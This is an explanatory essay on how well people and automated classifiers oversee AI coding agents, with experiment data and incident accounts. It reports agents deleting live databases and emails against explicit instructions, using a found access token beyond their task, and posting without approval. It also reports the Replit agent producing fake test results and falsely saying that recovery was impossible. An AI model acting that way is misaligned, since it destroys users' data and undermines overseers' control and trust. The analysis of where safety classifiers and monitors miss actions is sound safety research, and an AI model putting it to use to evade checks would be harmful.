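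Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who supervised a web agent on pages designed to manipulate visitors, such as pages with harmful settings already selected. Supervision helped avoid more of these traps, but it also increased the supervisors' mental load and narrowed their attention, so they could watch one part of the agent's work closely and miss a trap elsewhere.

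The last explanation is loss of skill, since people who no longer write code may gradually become worse at judging it. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers shows that skill helps reviewers, but not that they lose it by using agents. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to find that out.

### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and Ghosh, who also argued against fully autonomous agents, build on these mechanisms with Passi in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over more of the work, people practise it less and follow it less closely, so they lose some of the skill and awareness they need to notice a serious error. The argument extends an older idea from automation research that the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

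Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary is short and confident. If this approval counts as success in training, the agent will produce more such summaries, which make the next error even easier to miss. Each step is plausible, but the researchers present the loop as a risk and have not measured it in an agent that people use.

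Their evidence for lasting decline is indirect. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than approve an agent's actions. One study they cite found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that reviewers catch fewer errors. They also cite developers who describe supervising agents as dull. A stronger test would be to plant errors in the work given to the same reviewers at the start of a job and again six months later, and to compare them with a group that kept doing the work by hand.

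One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This is a reason to doubt that people will adapt soon, but not that they can adapt. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more hidden defects in their second round of tasks than in their first, so reviewers can improve quickly under some conditions.

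The evidence is mixed on whether better displays help reviewers catch errors. Better information reduced unsafe approvals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but a redesigned display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mainly made people faster and more confident. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree with the objection that the fault lies in the tools and that clearer explanations and logs would fix it. But they reply that people seldom read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise.

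The third objection is that training will make agents so reliable at doing what people want that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that laws require oversight now. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because different users want conflicting things. They think training agents on people's preferences would not solve this, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical.

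This reply leaves out a middle case, in which agents improve but still make errors. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10 per 1,000 actions to 1, while its reviewers grow less attentive and their catch rate falls from 50% to 10%. The number of errors that get through still drops, from 5 per 1,000 actions to 0.9. A declining catch rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that harm is rising. Harm does rise if the agent's error rate falls more slowly than the reviewers' miss rate rises, or if the company widens the agent's permissions on the assumption that someone is still watching.

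### Which remedies researchers have tested

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list about two dozen remedies but test none. Other researchers have tested a few, mostly changes to what reviewers see and how often they must decide.

The largest measured improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, each used by 20 people. The fullest display showed the user's original restriction, the exact action, and one statement of what the action would do given the earlier steps, with links to the evidence.

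| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts rather than organising them. The difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. With each of these displays, volunteers approved 7 of the 30 actions whose violation depended on a chain of several steps.

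Better review also takes more time. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are unsafe, and the rates in the table still apply. With the ordinary prompt, a reviewer catches four or five of them, refuses about 80 harmless actions and spends roughly 4.5 hours. With the fullest display, the reviewer catches seven or eight, refuses about 140 harmless actions and spends roughly 9 hours. For each extra unsafe action caught, the reviewer spends about an hour and a half more and refuses some 19 more harmless actions. The extra review is worthwhile if an unsafe action would leak customers' data, but not if it would take ten minutes to undo.

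A clearer display can also create false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used their early findings to design a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 people found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right. The test was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

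In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did not catch more errors. One group answered only the 10 prompts that an AI model flagged as doubtful, which included all 7 actions that went beyond the task. They blocked 53.9% of those 7, compared with 59.6% among people who answered all 18 prompts. But the people who answered all 18 spent less than two and a half minutes on them in total, so they had little time to tire. Fewer prompts might still help when fatigue builds up over a full working day.

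Another group in the same study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when prompted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, they had approved 133. Such rules protect people only when they settle the decision in advance. Yan cannot explain why this group approved so readily. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected.

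Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose, among other remedies, that a company occasionally plant a known error in the agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or get more training. In the earlier example with one dangerous command in 1,000, planting another 20 would raise the chance that a suspicious-looking command is a real or planted danger from 1.6% to about 26%, which would give reviewers a better reason to investigate.

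Anthropic's experiment used planted errors to measure attention, not to improve it. The closest test of improvement comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who told programmers after three tasks which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three tasks. Their checks were better aimed at each task's requirements, though they didn't check more often. Every participant received both feedback and practice, so the study can't separate their effects. Some participants also realised that the tasks contained traps, which is what planted errors are meant to teach, but this effect may wear off.

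Planted errors can also give a misleading catch rate if they are easier to spot than the agent's own. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. If a reviewer misses 60% of the agent's own errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the catch rate on planted errors is too high an estimate of how well the reviewer catches the agent's own. Someone still has to find the agent's own errors by another method, such as a slow and thorough audit of a sample. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

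They also propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and a person examines all of it together. This gives the reviewer more context than separate prompts do. But the programmers who missed 61% of hidden defects were looking at complete functions, so seeing the whole unit is not enough. That study had no group that reviewed the same code step by step, so it can't show whether batch review is better or worse.

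Rotation would move reviewers to other tasks before their attention fades. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi report no trial of it with people who supervise agents, but the experiment with 1,053 testers allows a rough estimate of its effect. If rotation kept every reviewer as alert as the testers were early in a session, it would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to about 17%. The gain could be larger in jobs where people approve hundreds of requests a day, since most of their decisions would otherwise come after the fiftieth prompt.

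## When human review is the last check

A reviewer who stops only 5% of dangerous commands still prevents harm if nothing else would have stopped them. A reviewer who stops all of them prevents none if another check would have caught every one. The fourth premise, that removing human reviewers removes the last check, therefore depends on which other checks a company has. It also depends on what "last check" means, since the phrase can have three meanings:

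- The check comes last in order. A developer who reads the agent's login repair after the automated tests have run is last in this sense, even if the tests catch every fault the developer could find.
- It is the only check. A developer who approves commands is the only check if the company has no tests, no automated action check and no later review.
- It is the only check that would catch a particular error. A company may have five checks, but perhaps only the developer knows that sessions should last an hour and not a day.

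Removing a check lets through only the errors that every other check would have missed. A check's place in the order does not determine how many such errors there are. For example, a developer's review of the plan before the agent starts is the first check, but it may be the only one that would catch the agent's intention to turn off session expiry.

### How far two checks overlap

The counts from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers are enough to work out how far people and the automated action check overlap.

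| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With both checks in place, 110 dangerous commands get through. That number rises to 116 without the person and 910 without the automated check. The person therefore catches 6 commands that the automated check misses, and the automated check catches 800 that the person misses.

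A reviewer's total catches can be a poor measure of what a company would lose without that reviewer. The company's records would show 143 catches by people if they answered before the automated check ran, but 6 if they answered afterwards with exactly the same attention.

Adding up the two checks' unique catches also understates the effect of removing both. The unique catches total 806, but removing both checks would let through 943 more commands, because both checks caught the other 137. In the extreme case, two identical checks have no unique catches, so a company could safely drop either one but not both.

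An hour of human review adds much less when an automated check already catches most of the same commands. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a person takes 16 seconds to answer each request, the median for ordinary prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The 1,053 dangerous commands would then be spread over about a million requests, which would take about 4,700 hours to answer. If the person is the only check, they catch one dangerous command for every 33 hours of work. If the automated check is also running, they catch one that it misses for every 780 hours. Those hours might still be worthwhile if the command would have wiped a customer database, but not if it would have deleted a test folder.

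If the two checks failed independently, people would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 16. They stopped 6. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap, so the commands that the automated check missed were probably harder for people as well. Ghanem gives the general rule, which comes from research in the 1980s on independently written programs. Applied to two checks, it is

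share missed by both = one check's miss rate × the other's miss rate + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Here the product of the miss rates, 86.4% × 11.0%, accounts for about 100 commands, and the covariance accounts for the other 10.

Ghanem stresses that independence depends on which two checks are compared and on the type of error. Anthropic built its automated check to stop commands like the ones in the experiment. If the error were a restart command with the wrong server name, a developer who knows which server is live could catch many more cases that the automated check misses. Even for the experiment's commands, the count of 6 is uncertain, since a repeat could easily produce 3 or 12.

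### How the automated check works

Auto mode is now the starting mode for new interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order in which the software handles each action, leaving aside some exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
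2. It allows actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder. People can review those edits later and reverse them.
3. It sends the rest, such as most shell commands and network requests, to a second AI model, the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route.

The classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic's engineers explain. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, answers only "block" or "allow". Allowed actions run, but if the filter blocks one, the model examines the same material again and reasons through the case before it answers. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. With the second stage, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overreaching ones. Anthropic accepted the additional misses to reduce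 needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations, such as "restarting the test server", so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which might contain malicious instructions.

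Withholding this material leaves the classifier without some information it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. For some commands, Claude Code supplies the missing information. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, it checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

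Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've looked", and the classifier treats them as reasons to block an action. But a limit can disappear when the software summarises a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

If the classifier blocks actions three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the blocked action does not run. The user can therefore step in after repeated blocks, but can't catch an action the classifier wrongly allows, because it runs without a prompt.

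### How often the automated check is wrong

The 17% comes from 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what one of Anthropic's staff wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody refused at the time or flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

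In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that were ambiguous in this way. The user's aim was clear, but the request left open which systems it covered, how far the effects could reach or how risky the action was. The 128 requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to block 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 37% of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier does not examine. But the classifier also missed 70% of the overreaching actions that reached it, and it blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

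| What the check had to stop | Share it missed | Harmless actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous commands in the tester experiment (Anthropic) | 11% | Not reported |
| Real overreaching actions (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Overreach after ambiguous requests, classified actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 70% | 32% |
| Overreach after ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | Not reported |

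The 0.4% comes from a separate sample of 10,000 ordinary actions. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. Since their test in April 2026, Anthropic has also given the classifier more information about the systems it protects. It did so after the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

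A human reviewer could matter most for ambiguous requests, because the user knows what they meant. If people caught 13.6% of these errors, independently of the automated check, the errors that only people caught would be 11% of all errors. In the tester experiment, that share was 0.6%. Nobody has run both checks on the same ambiguous requests, so the real figure could be well above or below 11%.

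The comparison of flagged sessions is closer to everyday use. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, and the gap held at every level of severity. However, Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions its safety system flagged in each mode. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. If it flagged equal shares, auto mode would be much better.

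The comparison also covers only accounts that had agreed to share data. Even a perfect version would show only which check works better alone. To find out what a person adds to the automated check, researchers would need sessions with both.

### Judging a command by what it does

A classifier that receives only a command's text has the same difficulty as a person who reads only the prompt, because the text does not always show what the command will do. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, which could include the source code.

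*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command in the workspace with the network switched off, and records which files changed and what the command tried to contact. A separate AI model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent what was wrong.

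The evaluation of Caper used 102 tasks in which a tool that the agent had to run would secretly destroy a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approval, 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper, which blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the same model had to predict the command's effects instead of observing them, it allowed less harm (3.9%) but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The main benefit of running the command was therefore fewer false alarms.

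The gain was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where harm occurred in 19.7% with no approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Agents finished less of their work safely under Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%). The figures for auto mode may not match the product, because Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model.

Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace. If a command sends an email or changes a record on another company's server, restoring the snapshot does not reverse it. The network therefore has to stay off during the trial, or the software has to imitate the outside service. An email to customers is easy to block, but a trial run cannot show the consequences of sending it.

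### Whether AI checkers share the agent's errors

By default, Claude Code's classifier and the agent it checks are both Claude models. If the two tend to misjudge the same situations, the classifier will miss a larger share of the agent's own errors than of other errors. It missed 17% of real overreaching actions and 11% of the commands planted in the tester experiment. The ratio Ghanem proposes for detecting shared errors would be about 1.5 here. But the planted commands were more obviously dangerous, so the difference doesn't prove that the models share errors.

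Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. The overlap was larger between models from the same company. It was also larger between more accurate models, even from different companies, so better models may be less independent checkers. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The models are now old, and multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong option, so the overlap may be smaller when models check an agent's actions.

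Coding agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 sequences of 20 programming requests, each request building on the code from the one before. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 16% of the sequences and all ten completed another 16%. If their failures were independent, we would expect fewer than one sequence in either group. Some sequences are harder than others, so this does not prove the models share particular weaknesses. Still, a company that replaces one model with another cannot expect the new one to succeed wherever the old one failed.

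Cuadron and Gupta also asked models to judge whether a finished piece of code was correct, without naming its author. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a higher figure for security reviews, in which models recognised 78.7% of 89 vulnerable pieces of their own code as vulnerable. But the models were told to look for security problems, and because all 89 pieces had a proven weakness, a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The two results are compatible if models are good at finding a named kind of fault and bad at deciding whether code is right overall.

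Part of the problem may be that models rate their own actions too favorably. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated actions they had just taken as safer and more correct than identical actions presented neutrally. The effect was weaker when a different model or a person had produced the action. Asking an agent "was that safe?" in the same conversation is therefore a weak check. Claude Code's classifier decides separately, without seeing the agent's explanations, which should reduce this bias but doesn't address errors the classifier and agent share because of similar training.

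Adding a review by another company's model may catch more errors than repeating the review with the same model. In a small experiment reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an OpenAI model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the OpenAI model, which may have been the stronger reviewer. The origin of some of the same-model review records is also uncertain.

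A second review can also add little when the agent has already caught most of its own errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude and OpenAI's Codex review their own drafts and found opposite results for the two. Its explanation is that Claude had probably caught most of the findable errors while writing, whereas Codex had checked less. How many errors only an AI reviewer catches therefore also depends on how thoroughly the agent checked its own work.

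Software that follows fixed rules is independent in a different way. A compiler rejects a malformed program whether a person or a model wrote it, because it shares no training with either. The weakness of such software, as Ghanem notes, is that each tool covers only some kinds of error. One that looks for memory errors won't detect a login session that lasts too long.

### Safeguards that need no reviewer

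Automated tests can stop an error without human review, but only if they check for the right thing. The agents Cuadron and Gupta studied usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An agent that misunderstands a request will often build the same misunderstanding into its tests. For example, it might wrongly set login sessions to last a day, then test that they last a day.

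Tests from an outside source helped more. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The share of sequences completed rose from 51% to 59%. The improvement was limited because agents repaired only a tenth to a third of their mistakes from that message. They repaired a quarter to a half when the message named the failing test. Repairs also increased the share of sequences in which the agent broke something that had worked before, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

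Running an agent in a sandbox limits what its errors can affect. OpenAI's Codex normally works in one and needs approval only for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and a separate AI agent reviewed the other 720. It denied 7. Codex then found a safer route in 4 of those cases and asked the user in the other 3. If a person had been required to approve every action outside the sandbox, they would have answered 720 prompts instead of 3.

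The reviewing agent denied 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions in OpenAI's tests, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee. The sandbox reduces how often the reviewer misses such actions, because fewer actions depend on its review. But an agent can still delete useful files inside the sandbox, where no reviewer checks its actions.

Narrow credentials work in a similar way. If the login agent's credentials are valid only on the test system, a restart command with the live server's name fails whether or not the developer notices the mistake. Someone has to decide once what access the agent needs, instead of judging every command.

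These limits make agents somewhat less useful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with a short list of permitted network addresses, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. All 12 completed fewer tasks under the restrictions, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. The restrictions made seven of the tasks impossible. The agents were not told about the limits and often kept trying until time ran out, so performance might drop less if a company told its agents what they could access. The study did not measure how much harm the restrictions would prevent.

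Other safeguards let people undo an error after it happens. With delayed deletion, a "deleted" table only disappears from view, and the system erases it later, for example after 30 days. A backup is a separate copy that someone can restore. Ghanem ranks reversibility above every other consideration when deciding how much autonomy to allow, because it "converts an error into a cost".

Suppose each run of the login agent has a 1% chance of wiping the test accounts, and rebuilding them by hand takes 40 hours. The expected loss is 24 minutes per run, so a two-minute approval is well worth it if the reviewer is reliable. With a nightly backup, restoring the accounts and redoing the day's changes takes 2 hours and 10 minutes, and the expected loss falls to 1.3 minutes. The approval then takes more time than it saves on average, even with a perfect reviewer.

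A backup protects the accounts only if it works, the agent cannot delete it, and somebody notices the loss before the company discards the old copies. It also has no effect on information that has already left the company. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed agents the effects of each command after it ran and let them reverse the changes. On the broader set of tasks, harm occurred in 21.2% of cases, no better than the 19.7% with no approval, partly because nobody can take back a password once it is sent.

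### Errors that only a person would stop

Whether a developer's approval is the last check can differ from one error to the next within the same job.

| Error in the login repair | What else would stop it or undo the harm | Is the approval the last check? |
|---|---|---|
| The edited function crashes | The automated tests | No |
| The agent wipes the table of test accounts | Last night's backup | No |
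| A restart command names the live server | Credentials that work only on the test system | Only if the credentials are broader |
| Sessions last a day, but company policy is an hour | A later reader of the code who knows the policy | Only if nobody reads the code before release |
| The agent emails all customers about a fault that affected only the test system | Nothing, if the automated check allows it | Yes |

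The code with the wrong session length runs and the mistaken email arrives, so they are errors only because the company wanted something else. Ghanem argues that every automated check compares work with a stated requirement, and that only the people the system serves can decide whether the requirement is right. On this view, people still set the requirements, answer for the results, and have the ability to stop the system, none of which involves approving individual actions. A developer could state the one-hour policy before the agent starts, and an automated test could then enforce it on every later change.

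Requirements written in advance can't cover everything. Few developers would think to write "do not email customers about faults on the test system" before an agent had tried it. When an error is unforeseen and irreversible, a person who reviews the action before it happens may be the only one able to stop it.

This is consistent with Anthropic's advice that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's engineers also say that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully checking every action. But the reviewer also needs the right information. A developer who sees the email's text and recipients, but doesn't know that the fault never reached the live system, has no reason to reject it.

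## Incidents in which an agent's error got through

We can roughly test this reasoning against published incidents by asking what the agent could do in each one, which checks were in place, whether a reviewer would probably have caught the error, and what limited or undid the harm. Most of the details come from the people and companies involved, who have an interest in who gets blamed.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

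PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

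The agent tried to fix a mismatched credential by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave full access to the account. The agent then sent a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

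PocketOS's and Cursor's written rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway's API, which other software uses to send Railway requests, carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have been delayed for 48 hours, during which the customer could have cancelled it. Railway's staff knew about this difference. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

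Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands. A prompt would have shown the developer the word "volumeDelete" and an identification number, but not whether the volume belonged to the test system or the live one. A developer who expected no deletions would have had good reason to refuse, but one who assumed, as the agent apparently did, that the deletion would affect only the test system might well have approved it. A prompt would not have guaranteed a refusal, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

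If the token could only change domains, the request would have failed even with nobody watching. Crane complains that Railway offers no way to limit tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to as little as a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway did not make this option obvious. But those limits restrict where a token works more than what it can do, so a token for managing the live system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's database.

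Reports of how much data PocketOS lost differ mainly because they describe different days. When Crane published his account on Saturday, the company was running on a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote two days later that PocketOS was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", which was true on Saturday but not after the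 recovery.

Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. A developer's approval would therefore not have been the last check. But the recovery was slow, and the rental firms did their work by hand in the meantime. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, yet more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Most of the delay seems to have come from finding out that usable copies existed.

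### Instructions in place of approvals

Replit is a service where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, and it also reportedly produced fake data and test results.

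The agent had permission to change the live database, and the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. If Replit had required approval for each database change, Lemkin would probably have caught this one. Every change is wrong during a freeze, so he would only have needed to notice that the command changed something, not understand it. Replit could also have enforced the freeze without him by making the live database read-only until he lifted it.

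After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version. He tried, and it worked, according to a post of his quoted by LatestLY. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already stated that restoring an earlier version also reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started over from nothing, the false report would have done more damage than the deletion.

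An agent's explanation of its own error may not describe what produced the error, because the model writes it afterwards, in answer to a question. Crane calls the PocketOS agent's list of the rules it broke a "confession", and Replit's agent wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The commands in the log are better evidence than either statement.

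In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, runs on the user's own computer. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when she connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

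According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the long job apparently triggered a summary of the earlier conversation that left out Yue's instruction. The test inbox may never have been large enough to cause this problem, so the weeks of success there were poor evidence that the agent was ready for the main inbox. A company takes a similar risk if it relaxes approvals after an agent builds a good record and then gives the agent longer jobs.

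Yue noticed the error, but a reviewer catches an error only if they can also stop it. Screenshots that Willison describes show her asking what was going on while the agent ran commands to move her mail to the trash. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut down the processes. She could review each deletion beforehand only if the agent remembered to ask, and during the run she had no stop control within reach.

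The summary would not have removed an approval prompt built into the software, or a credential that let the agent read mail but not delete it. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. The harm was probably limited, since email services usually keep deleted mail in the trash for a while.

### Errors that passed through a person

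In the cases so far, nobody approved the harmful action, as far as we know. At Meta in March 2026, an agent's error did harm only because a person acted on it. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information reports that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, the advice was inaccurate, and after an employee followed it, sensitive company and user data became accessible to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. The database bases its entry on press reports and describes much of it as alleged. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

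The agent posted its answer before the engineer could read it. The engineer might have missed the mistake anyway, having asked the agent to do the analysis. The employee who followed the advice could have questioned it, but people often look for answers on a forum because they don't know the subject well, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong answer.

Narrow permissions for the agent would not have prevented this, because the agent only needed to be able to post text. The damage came through the employee's own access to Meta's systems. When people carry out an agent's advice, the worst outcome depends on what those people can change. Meta could limit the potential damage by requiring a second person to approve changes to data access, whether an agent or a colleague suggested them.

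Amazon described a similar failure in the same month, after its shopping site had several outages within a week. It said that in one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages, and said its systems had let the engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. If the tool had shown the source of its advice, the engineer could have checked the wiki's date.

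Both failures are evidence that a person between an agent and a live system is not automatically a check on the agent. They are weaker evidence about formal review, because neither person was acting as a reviewer, and people who expect to find errors may look harder than people who want an answer.

### Companies that brought back human sign-off

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made human review compulsory after an agent disrupted one of its services. In December 2025 its coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. This caused a 13-hour outage of one system in parts of mainland China, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. An employee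 told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to The Stack.

Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributes the disruption to a person who had misconfigured the access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says the outage affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. Even so, it added "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to its live systems.

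The two accounts are compatible on the main point, which is that AWS had a sign-off rule and a mistake in the permissions let an agent act without sign-off. A review requirement is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. The new rule seems to require review of access to live systems rather than of every command. People might pay more attention to an occasional decision about access than to the hundredth prompt of the day, but they would have to decide without knowing what the agent will later do. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies to an agent's access.

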